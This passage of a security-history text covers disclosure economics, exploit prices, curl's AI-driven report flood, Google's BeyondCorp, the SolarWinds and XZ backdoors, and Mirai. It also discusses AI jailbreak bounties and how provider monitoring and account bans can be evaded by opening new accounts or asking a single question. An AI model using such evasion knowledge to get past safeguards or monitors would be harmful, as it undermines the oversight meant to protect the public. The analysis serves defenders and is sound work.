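Eric Rescorla questioned the whole enterprise in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that no attacker knows about. If the researcher reports it, the patch reveals it, and attackers go after everybody who is slow to update. If the researcher says nothing, the flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently. Write *p* for the chance of that, *H* for the harm a secret attack would do, and *D* for the harm to slow updaters. Reporting is better only if

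*p* × *H* > *D*.

If a program contains a huge number of flaws, *p* is tiny and keeping a flaw secret may be safer than reporting it. Reporting could still improve security in the long run if it eventually left few flaws to find. Rescorla looked for this effect in the dates of flaw reports for several operating systems and found no clear sign that the rate of reports was falling.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter had better data for *Milk or Wine* (2006), which covered 15 releases of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They used OpenBSD's records of code changes to work out when programmers had introduced each flaw. About 62 percent of the reported flaws predated the study period. The rate at which people reported these old flaws fell slowly, but the decline was statistically significant. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found.

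Yet OpenBSD still contained the decades-old flaw that Mythos Preview found, so the decline that Ozment and Schechter measured was in flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. Chrome had a similar history. Chromium Blog (2014) announced that Chrome's flaws had become harder to find, and Google tripled its top published reward from $5,000 to $15,000. Twelve years later, a single Chrome release fixed 230 flaws.

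The size of *p* is easier to estimate. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that a second party had independently discovered 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. At 12.7 percent, reporting is better whenever a secret attack would do more than about eight times the harm of attacks on slow updaters. The data can't include flaws that attackers found and kept secret, so the true rate may be higher. On the other hand, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that bounty hunters, in-house teams and attackers tend to find different kinds of flaw in Chrome and Firefox. The paper recommends paying hunters more for the kinds that attackers use.

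AI models have probably raised *p*, because people who search the same code with the same models will tend to find the same flaws. This strengthens the case for reporting, since an attacker with one of those models is more likely to find a flaw that a researcher leaves unreported.

### What exploit brokers pay

A researcher who doesn't want to report a flaw can sell it. Exploit brokers buy working exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish price lists. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without the owner touching it. In 2024 its competitor Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits. Crowdfense's top price for any phone exploit in 2019 was $3 million.

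These prices suggest that sandboxes and mitigations have made attacks on phones and browsers too expensive for ordinary criminals. But the prices are a rough measure, because they are advertised maximums and few outsiders learn what a broker paid. A high price can reflect strong demand as well as difficult work, and a large supply can lower it. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had received too many. A buyer can also use one exploit against many people, so the cost per victim may be low.

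Brokers' prices aren't directly comparable with bounties. Crowdfense offered 12 times Google's $250,000 bounty for a Chrome exploit, but a broker pays for a reliable exploit and for the seller's silence. Brokers' published price lists also predate models like Mythos Preview, which built Windows exploits from patches for about $2,000 each. Those flaws already had fixes, so that figure doesn't show what an exploit for a secret flaw would cost, but it gives some reason to expect prices to fall.

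### curl and the flood of reports

AI made vulnerability reports easier to write before it made flaws easier to find. The volunteers and few paid developers who maintain curl, a data-transfer program, had run a bug bounty through HackerOne since April 2019, with an outside fund paying the rewards. It produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. More than 15 percent of reports used to describe real flaws. In 2025 that share fell below 5 percent, as people sent in long, confident reports of flaws that AI models had made up, and the maintainers had to disprove each one. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the program would close on 31 January 2026.

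Stenberg suspected that the money attracted the junk reports. Money can't have been the only cause, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid rewards and the number of reports they received stayed flat or declined slightly.

The junk reports then disappeared. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026, still without rewards, and by April the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. Ending the rewards probably helped, but Stenberg mainly credited better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

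Good reports were harder to cope with than bad ones, because each real flaw needs a fix and a public advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that reports were coming in more than once a day and that his wife was worried about his working hours. By November, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had paid for in almost seven years.

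Most were minor. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reported that one release that year fixed 18 flaws, all of low or medium severity, including one that dated from 2001. But in September, Anthropic's scanner for open-source code found one of the worst in a long time. In November the scanner sent curl 45 reports at once. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last described the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it was meant to fix.

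Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help with the work. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Bounty programs normally keep flaws private until a patch is ready, but curl could now manage this only for serious flaws.

### Paying for jailbreaks

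AI companies use bounties mainly to look for universal jailbreaks. In its first such round, Anthropic invited people to attack an experimental set of classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got full answers to ten forbidden questions. It reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

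In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a more usable version for a week, challenging them to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, and four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time. That May it offered up to $25,000 in another invitation-only round.

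OpenAI has run a series of bounties for biology jailbreaks, some of which also covered chemistry. A jailbreak must work from a fresh conversation, and for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 it also had to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation.

| Model | Opened | Questions to clear | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
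| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Not announced | $50,000 |

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made the series a permanent private program. It doubled the reward without explaining why (OpenAI, 2026). Universal jailbreaks may have become harder to find, as Chrome's flaws had by 2014, or too few skilled people may have applied. In the announcement, OpenAI also doesn't say whether anyone won the earlier rounds. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

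The secrecy is easier to defend for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Proving that a biology jailbreak works means showing the dangerous answers it produced, and a published jailbreak may still work in a slightly altered form or on another company's model. A software bounty can let the hunter publish after the patch because the patch removes the flaw.

### One flaw or a family of them

When the web shop's programmer adds the missing check, other people can read the new line and confirm that it runs every time someone asks for an invoice. The flaw is then gone for every customer, however an attacker words the request.

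A developer that receives a jailbreak has no such line to add. It typically trains the model or a classifier to block the jailbreak and many variations on it. This can achieve more than a patch, because it may also stop related jailbreaks that nobody has reported. But the developer can test only a sample of the inputs that rely on the same idea, so a hunter who rewords the original may still get through. It may then be unclear whether the reworded version counts as a duplicate or a new find.

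Software can also contain several flaws of the same kind. Stenberg describes an "army" of researchers who use AI models to examine each curl fix as soon as it appears and look for similar mistakes. Curl's maintainers can search all of its roughly 185,000 lines of code for the same mistake, but nobody can search all the messages that a person might send to a language model.

It is therefore harder to tell whether jailbreaks run out. Ozment and Schechter used OpenBSD's public records to date each flaw and found that the rate of discovery fell. To do the same for jailbreaks, an outsider would need to know how many distinct ones hunters had found in each version of a safeguard, and in how many hours. OpenAI's early rounds offered the full reward only for the first universal jailbreak, so hunters had less reason to look for a second. Anthropic published hours and results for two rounds, but it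 changed the classifiers and the questions between them, so the results don't show a trend.

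## Google after Operation Aurora: planning for intruders already inside

In 2010, the year it began paying outsiders to report flaws in Chrome, Google disclosed that intruders had been inside its corporate network. It then rebuilt the network on the assumption that an attacker is already inside, an approach security specialists call "assume breach". Chrome's sandbox applies the same idea to a single program. AI providers do something comparable when they look for abusers among their customers.

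### The break-in

In *A new approach to China* (12 January 2010), Google reported that it had detected the attack in mid-December. Attackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals. Google believed that they mainly wanted to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. They seemed to have reached only two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the account's creation date.

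According to a New York Times report retold in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*, the attackers sent an instant message to a Google employee in China. The employee followed a link to a malicious website, which infected the computer. From there the attackers took over the computers of software developers at Google's headquarters, and within two days they had stolen the source code of a program that controlled access to almost all of Google's web services. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* identifies the program as Gaia. The attackers apparently took no passwords.

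Kent Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, described the security of the time as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Google had strong defenses around its network, but anyone who got past them had wide access, so one click in China could endanger source code in California.

### BeyondCorp

Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compared the usual corporate network to a medieval castle, which trusts everyone who has crossed the drawbridge. Employees working elsewhere crossed it with a VPN, an encrypted connection that puts a distant computer on the internal network. Ward and Beyer thought companies should assume that the internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. Under BeyondCorp, Google put its internal applications on the internet and made access depend on the person and the device, so an engineer in a coffee shop could do the same work as one at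 headquarters. When an engineer opens the program for reviewing code, this happens:

1. The laptop sends its request to an access proxy, a server that stands in front of the internal applications. It presents a certificate that identifies it as one particular machine in Google's inventory.
2. The engineer signs in with a password and a second proof of identity, and receives a token that soon expires.
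3. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the engineering group, that the laptop is a company machine in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level.
4. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the request. It repeats the checks for every later request, too.

A machine's trust level changes with its condition. According to *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a laptop without a critical patch might reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen laptop might reach nothing.

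Like the Air Force panel's reference monitor, the proxy checked every request, but nobody tried to make the whole system small enough to prove correct. It based its decisions on more than 15 sources of data about Google's devices, and a typing error in one of them could lock an employee out.

Google took care not to disrupt people's work, as Chrome's designers had. Software on each employee's computer first recorded which connections the new rules would block, without blocking them. Google turned on the blocking only for people whose traffic had stayed more than 99.99 percent within the rules over 30 days, and who could turn it off if something broke. After another 30 days without trouble, a computer was ready to move to the new network. Services that could not yet comply got exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date. The exceptions complicated the system and made it harder to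 tell employees why they had been refused access.

The change was also slow. Ward and Beyer described a migration that was still under way almost five years after the attack. In the Berkman Klein Center's *9 Years After* (2019), the security executive Andy Ellis said that his own parallel effort had taken nine years.

BeyondCorp would have made the first infected computer less useful to the Aurora attackers, because being on Google's network would have gained them nothing. But they reportedly went on to control developers' own computers, and a developer's laptop in good standing, with the developer signed in, passes every BeyondCorp check. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) introduced a newer Google design in July that decides on each action separately instead of admitting someone to a whole application. It can demand further proof or cut off access when an action looks risky.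 For example, a developer who edits a few files a day might be asked for further proof when trying to copy thousands. The rules also cover AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for an employee. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report that early versions detect more abuse of access, but they give no figures.

### Limiting and ending an intrusion

If an attacker takes over the computer that prints labels in the web shop's packing room, that computer may be able to open the customer database on a castle-style network simply because both are inside. Least privilege limits the damage by giving each person and program only the access the job needs, so the packing clerk's account can read the day's addresses but not invoices. Network segmentation also limits it by dividing the network into parts with controlled connections between them, so the label computer can't contact the database at all.

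The shop also has to notice the attacker. Logs record who connected to what and when, and endpoint detection software, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon, watches each computer for suspicious behavior. Many routers and other network devices can't run detection software, so some spies hide on them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a tool used by such spies, lasted 393 days on average, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Such a company can't find out how the intruder got in or what they took, and may have to tell its customers to assume their data was stolen. Mandiant advises keeping logs longer, and copying them at once to a central store because intruders erase them.

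Once the shop notices, a response team disconnects the affected computers and removes the intruder. The team may have little time, because some gangs specialize in breaking in and hand their access over to others. The median time before the second gang had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first gang now often installs the second gang's software during the break-in. The second gang may take longer to act on its access. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed before it began working by hand. Mandiant therefore wants response teams to treat a minor infection as urgent, while it still affects a single computer.

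Backups matter most against ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, as WannaCry did. Ransomware gangs therefore target backups, and in one case they deleted millions of backup files from cloud storage, along with dozens of backups of local systems. A backup needs to be out of reach of anyone who controls the main network. Staff also need to practice restoring from it on separate machines to find out whether it works before they depend on it.

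### Dwell time

The usual measure of how quickly intruders are detected is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before being found. The median across Mandiant's investigations fell from 205 days in 2014 to 146 in 2015, according to SecurityWeek. It had reached 16 days by 2022 and 10 by 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The table splits three of these years by who found the intruder. The 2015 split comes from SC Media's *Companies quicker to detect breaches, hackers more aggressive*, which calls its figures averages, and the 2024 split comes from Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*.

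| Year | All cases | Found by the victim's own staff | Reported by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 146 days | 56 days | 319.5 days |
| 2024 | 11 days | 10 days | 26 days |
| 2025 | 14 days | 9 days | 25 days |

These figures come from real incidents, which makes them better than a survey, but they cover only targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated. They leave out organizations that never noticed their intruders or dealt with them without Mandiant's help. The mix of cases also changes from year to year.

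Ransomware has a large effect on that mix. A spy wants to stay hidden, but a ransomware gang announces itself when it has finished so that it can get paid. A short dwell time may therefore mean only that the gang worked fast. In 2024, the median was 5 days when the attackers themselves told the victim. Suppose an investigator handles seven intrusions lasting 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120 days, with a median of 20. If the next year brings the same seven and two more ransomware cases of 5 days each, the median drops to 10, although nobody has become better at finding intruders.

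The median time before intruders were detected fell from 16 days to 10 in 2023. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) presented this as an improvement in the world's defenses, but said that a larger share of ransomware, 23 percent of cases against 18, had probably driven it. By 2025 ransomware's share was down to 13 percent and the median had risen again. Mandiant attributes that rise mainly to espionage and to North Koreans who get remote jobs under false names. Each kind of case had a median of 122 days. The North Korean cases are also a problem for BeyondCorp, because the employer gives these intruders a valid account and often a laptop.

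The decline since 2015 is too large for ransomware to explain easily. Intrusions reported by outsiders typically went undetected for most of a year then and for less than a month now, and Mandiant now counts ransom notes separately. Victims' own staff also found the intruder first in 52 percent of cases in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2022. Detection has probably improved a great deal, though Mandiant's figures can't show how much any one tool contributed. But 14 days is still a long time for an intruder to go undetected, since Mandiant said in 2024 that its own red teams, the successors of the Air Force's tiger teams, needed only five to seven days on average to reach their goals.

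### Watching accounts for AI misuse

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can look for abusers in much the same way. It can monitor accounts, ban abusers, share what it learns with the authorities and other companies, and publish some of it in threat reports.

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic labeled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and made the case public on 13 November. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer networks. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the tool automated 80 to 90 percent of the work of attacking about 30 organizations, from scouting a target to gathering data for theft. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to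 a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

*AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) lists the targets as government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers. The attackers had breached a small number of them by the time Anthropic stopped the campaign. Cutting off Claude could slow the attackers' next steps, but it could not retrieve data they had already copied. Anthropic could see the attackers' requests to Claude across the whole campaign because they all went through its servers, while each victim's logs covered only the attack on its own network. The public account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot check it against the conversations.

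Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to weapons. Anthropic says these are its most notable cases, not typical ones, so they don't show how much misuse it catches or how quickly.

Two of the biological cases show how little a ban may achieve. In May a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller serving dozens of life scientists and banned the accounts. The operator was back within days, and within weeks Claude was again giving the project editorial help, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks to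 plan experiments on bird flu.

Intent is also harder for an AI company to judge than for a company defending its own network, where strangers don't belong. People who abuse an AI model are customers, and they may ask the same question as a scientist working on a vaccine. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told reporters that nobody announces a plan to build a weapon the way a comic-book villain would. Anthropic banned the scientists in its biological cases but told readers it could not say they had meant harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

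### Harm that takes one answer or a thousand

Detecting an intruder helps because most intrusions take time. The Aurora attackers had to move from one computer to another before they reached anything valuable, and a ransomware gang does most of its damage at the end. Even after a theft, a company can change its passwords and rebuild its systems. But a dangerous answer from an AI model does its harm as soon as the user reads it, and the user still has the information after the account is banned.

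How much this matters depends on how many answers the user needs. Suppose monitoring has a 1 percent chance of catching an abuser at each message, independently of the others, and the provider bans the account at once. The chance of getting through *n* messages is 0.99^*n*, which is 99 percent for one message, about 37 percent for 100, and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. Monitoring that would rarely catch someone asking a single question could therefore stop almost anyone whose project takes thousands of messages, like the bird flu researcher's.

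That result assumes that a ban is final, but a banned user can open a new account and continue with the answers they already have. At the same rate of detection, an account lasts 100 messages on average, so a project of 1,000 messages would take about ten accounts. If each new account took three days to set up, the bans would delay the project by about a month. Bans work much better if the provider can recognize returning users, but they don't help when a user needs only one answer. In that case, the provider's classifiers have to block the answer before the user sees it.

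## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: attacks through trusted suppliers

A company that checks every person and laptop, as Google now does, still installs software that other people wrote. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker breaks into a software supplier, or joins it, and plants code in a product that customers then install. The planted code is often a backdoor, a hidden way into every computer that runs it. The web shop could fix every flaw in its own programs and still let an intruder in by installing a supplier's next update.

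### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that monitors and manages network devices. Many American government agencies used it. Intruders had entered the company's network by January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. That October they tested whether they could add code to Orion.

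Software companies usually store their source code in one place and use an automatic build system to turn it into the finished program. The intruders put a tool on SolarWinds' build system that inserted the backdoor as the system compiled Orion. SolarWinds concluded that they had not changed its stored source code, so a programmer who reviewed that code would not have found the backdoor.

SolarWinds then signed the result. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a file, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If somebody alters the file after signing, the check fails. The intruders had altered Orion before the company signed it, so the check succeeded and correctly showed that the unsafe update came from SolarWinds.

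Customers could download the poisoned updates from late March to early June 2020. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes what happened on a customer's server:

1. Orion loads the backdoor as one of its ordinary plug-ins.
2. The backdoor waits for up to two weeks. It then looks for security tools and does nothing while certain ones are running.
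3. It looks up an internet address that contains the name of the customer's network in coded form, which tells the attackers whose server it is.
4. If the customer interests them, the attackers send commands that resemble Orion's normal traffic, and install more tools.

As many as 18,000 customers downloaded an update that contained a backdoor. Some never installed it, and others ran Orion on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers went on to break into fewer than 100 customers, though news reports sometimes gave the number of victims as 18,000. Nine federal agencies were among those broken into.

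The attack went unnoticed for almost nine months, Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the attack and was itself a victim. The intruders had spent several months in its network, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), FireEye's chief executive told Congress how his staff had found them. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Employees often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but the staff checked and learned that this employee had not registered the phone. After exhausting almost every other lead, they translated all of Orion back into readable code and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and published their findings the next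 day.

FireEye discovered the attack because, like Google after Aurora, it required a second proof of identity and watched for odd changes to accounts already inside its network. It also had investigators with rare skills. Other organizations had some of the same evidence. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the company's Orion server had contacted the attackers' domain on 29 September, more than ten weeks before the announcement. According to The Washington Times (2021), Senator Mark Warner complained that the government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity operation had missed the attack.

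In January 2021, CISA (2021) and other American agencies called the attackers "likely Russian in origin". In April the White House (2021) formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said American intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in this. The British government agreed, while the European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record. Russia denied any involvement. The public has not seen the intelligence behind the accusation, but FireEye had independently concluded from the attackers' discipline and narrow choice of targets that it faced a foreign intelligence service.

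SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the results. An attacker now has to alter all three builds in the same way to avoid detection.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is an open-source data compression program, and one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code for more than two years and eventually became a maintainer, with the power to change the project's code. The Intercept (2024) reported that users fairly new to the project meanwhile complained that Collin was too slow, and that some said he should hand over control.

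Tan targeted OpenSSH, the remote-login program. OpenSSH does not use XZ, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified it to report its status to the software that manages background programs. That change brought in a library that relied on XZ's compression library, so XZ's code ran inside the program that decides who may log in.

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that Tan had hidden most of the code in two compressed files labeled as test data. Test files for a compression program are often deliberately corrupted, so nobody expects to make sense of them. The instructions for unpacking these files were in the release packages that Tan put together, but not in the public source code. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) noted that someone who read the public code would have seen nothing wrong. Tan also signed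 the packages, so their signatures were valid.

Once installed, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check a user's cryptographic key. An attacker who sent the right hidden commands could then run any program on the computer. Privilege separation would have contained the earlier flaw in another compression library, but it would not have contained this backdoor. The XZ backdoor loaded when OpenSSH started, before the program split in two, so it was also in the fully privileged monitor.

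The first poisoned release of XZ came out in late February 2024 and the second on 9 March. Andres Freund, a software engineer who didn't consider himself a security researcher, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. A tool that checks programs for memory errors had also started reporting problems. Freund traced both issues to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first poisoned release.

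By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, along with openSUSE Tumbleweed, which delivers new software continuously. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, nobody seemed to have used it yet. Within a few more weeks, it might have reached the stable versions that companies run on their servers. No standard security measure caught it. The attacker had been careless about the backdoor's speed. The second release had already fixed some of the errors it caused, so a third might have fixed the delay.

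Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The attacker's patience and skill suggest an intelligence service, but when the story broke, The Intercept found no indication whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer was responsible. According to BTW Media, the project's security record lists the incident as still under investigation. Freund considered whether someone had taken over an honest maintainer's computer, but thought it less likely because Tan had written to several mailing lists about the supposed fixes.

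### Poisoned updates in 2026

Mandiant's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) reported an attack on the company that makes the backup program AOMEI Backupper. From April to July 2026, the attackers repeatedly changed files on the company's update servers for five to ten minutes at a time, then restored the originals, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026). One of the files told each customer's computer which package to download and which checksum to expect. A checksum is a short number computed from a file to reveal changes. The attackers replaced both entries, so the malicious package passed the check.

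On 28 May, ManageEngine's detection software recorded AOMEI Backupper installing a remote-control program on the computers of two unrelated customers. Both customers had set the detection software to log suspicious activity without blocking it. ManageEngine told AOMEI on 7 June, and AOMEI suggested that somebody had altered the files in transit. ManageEngine's researchers then checked the servers and found only clean files. They kept watching and on 16 July caught a malicious file that was available for only a few minutes. Google has not linked the attackers to any country.

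| Defense | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | AOMEI Backupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or checksum | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Review of source code | Source code was clean | Public code lacked the trigger | Attackers changed files on the server |
| Prompt updating | Spread the backdoor | Spread the backdoor | Spread the backdoor |
| Detection software | Backdoor avoided it | Backdoor avoided some analysis tools | Logged the attack but did not block it |
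| First clue | An unexpected second phone | A half-second delay | An unexpected program |

In all three cases, people who updated promptly were more exposed. Waiting a month or two before updating would have protected most users from the XZ backdoor, but it would have done little against the SolarWinds attack, which nobody discovered until more than half a year after the last poisoned update was released. Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer, which is dangerous now that attackers can build exploits from patches in hours.

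Memory-safe languages don't protect against these attacks either, because planted code can follow all of a language's rules. In August, Arghire (2026) reported in *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers* that hackers had poisoned arrayref, a popular package that Rust programmers build into their own software. According to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026), Amazon blamed a North Korean group for a surge in such attacks on open-source software.

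Some supply-chain attacks are quick. On 2 November 2026, an attacker put a fake update on the servers of OPSShield, whose cPGuard program protects web servers, about ten hours after first probing the company. About 2,950 customer servers installed it in a little over 70 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). As with CrowdStrike's faulty file, a staged release would have limited the damage. OPSShield attributed the attacker's speed to AI tools, but it had some reason to stress the attacker's abilities when explaining its own break-in.

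### Zero-days and the spyware trade

Attackers can also get into well-defended systems with zero-days. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. Of the 90 in 2025, 43 were in products for businesses, and 21 of those were in security and networking products, which attract attackers because they have wide access to a network.

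Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, though some of these attributions were only probable. It traced 18 to commercial spyware vendors, 15 to state espionage groups and nine to criminals seeking money, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. Groups linked to China accounted for at least ten of the 15 state espionage cases.

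Spyware vendors develop or buy exploits, mostly for phones and browsers, and sell customers the ability to use them. A Google engineer told The Record that most of the vendors his team tracks "primarily sell to nation-states". If so, governments may have been behind as many as 33 of the 42. A government without skilled hackers of its own can now buy much the same access as a government that has them.

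The ranking could easily be wrong, because Google attributed fewer than half of the zero-days and can count only the ones that somebody detected. State groups concentrate on routers and security appliances, where attacks are harder to detect, so Google probably underestimates their share.

Some state groups combine zero-days with attacks on suppliers. Charrier and colleagues describe Chinese spies who broke into technology companies with the BRICKSTORM tool and may have stolen source code and design documents. The spies could use these to find new flaws in the companies' products and then exploit them against customers. The SolarWinds intruders also moved files that the company believes contained its source code.

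### Who gets through

Ordinary security measures have made mass attacks more expensive, mostly by raising the cost per victim. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million. A criminal who earns $500 per victim has to reach 4,000 people before they install the patch just to break even. A spy agency that would pay $5 million to read one minister's messages needs only one victim. Raising the price to $4 million would double the number of victims the criminal needs, but the agency would still buy the exploit. This explains how worms could become rare while spies kept breaking in.

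The divide between criminals and states is blurred. Criminals used nine zero-days in 2025, and whoever attacked cPGuard needed less than a day. But a patient, well-funded attacker can keep looking until they find a weak supplier, while a criminal usually moves on to an easier victim.

The attackers also limited the damage by choice. Nearly all of the customers who downloaded the SolarWinds update escaped further harm, most of them because they had little intelligence value. GAO noted that the attackers could have used the same access for far more destructive operations. Spies hold back because each extra break-in raises the risk of discovery, and the break-in at FireEye exposed the whole operation. An attacker who wanted to cause as much harm as possible would have had less reason for restraint.

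An AI safeguard that takes a skilled team weeks to defeat should likewise stop most people who would misuse a model, but probably not an intelligence service. If one successful attack could do enormous harm, the developer also can't rely on the attacker to hold back.

### Would a verified kernel have helped?

Roger Schell, who came up with the security kernel, argued for decades that professional attackers prefer planted flaws. Testing is unlikely to reveal such a flaw, because the attacker picks a trigger that testers won't hit by chance. In his view, only high-assurance design resists planted code, because the makers of a verified kernel must account for every line.

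The XZ Utils attack supports part of his argument. The 1972 panel's standard would have required a login program to get the same scrutiny as the kernel, and designers who had to justify every line of that program would hardly have included a compression library just so it could report its status.

A verified kernel controls what each program may reach, but it does not check whether an update to a program is malicious. Administrators chose to install SolarWinds' Orion software, which needed access to devices across the network to do its job. The backdoor ran as part of Orion, so it had the same access, and a proof about the kernel would have remained true throughout the attack.

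A verified kernel might still have stopped the stolen data from leaving. Under the Orange Book's rule against writing to a lower security level, a program that had read secret files could not have sent anything to the public internet. SolarWinds customers whose Orion servers had no internet access got much the same protection without a verified kernel, because the backdoor on those servers never received a command.

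## Mirai, abandoned devices and open-weight models: what cannot be patched

SolarWinds could at least send its customers a clean version of Orion once it knew about the backdoor. Many makers of cheap cameras and routers can't update a device after selling it, and a developer that publishes an AI model's weights can't update the copies people have downloaded. A camera's owner would usually welcome a fix, but somebody who downloads a model to misuse it would not.

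### The Mirai botnet

Suppose the web shop puts a camera in its packing room and connects it to the internet so that the owner can look in from home. The camera is a small computer that accepts remote logins with a username and password set at the factory, often the same on every unit. In August 2016 a worm called Mirai began searching the internet for devices like this and trying logins from a list of 62 common factory ones until one worked. It didn't need a memory error or other subtle flaw.

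Each infected device then waited for orders from Mirai's operators. A group of computers controlled this way is called a botnet. The operators used theirs for denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines send a website so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get through. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked Mirai for seven months and found that it peaked at about 600,000 infected devices.

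According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai's attacks in September 2016 on a security blogger's site and the hosting provider OVH reached nearly a terabit (a trillion bits) per second. In October the botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of many large websites, and much of the web became unreachable on the American East Coast.

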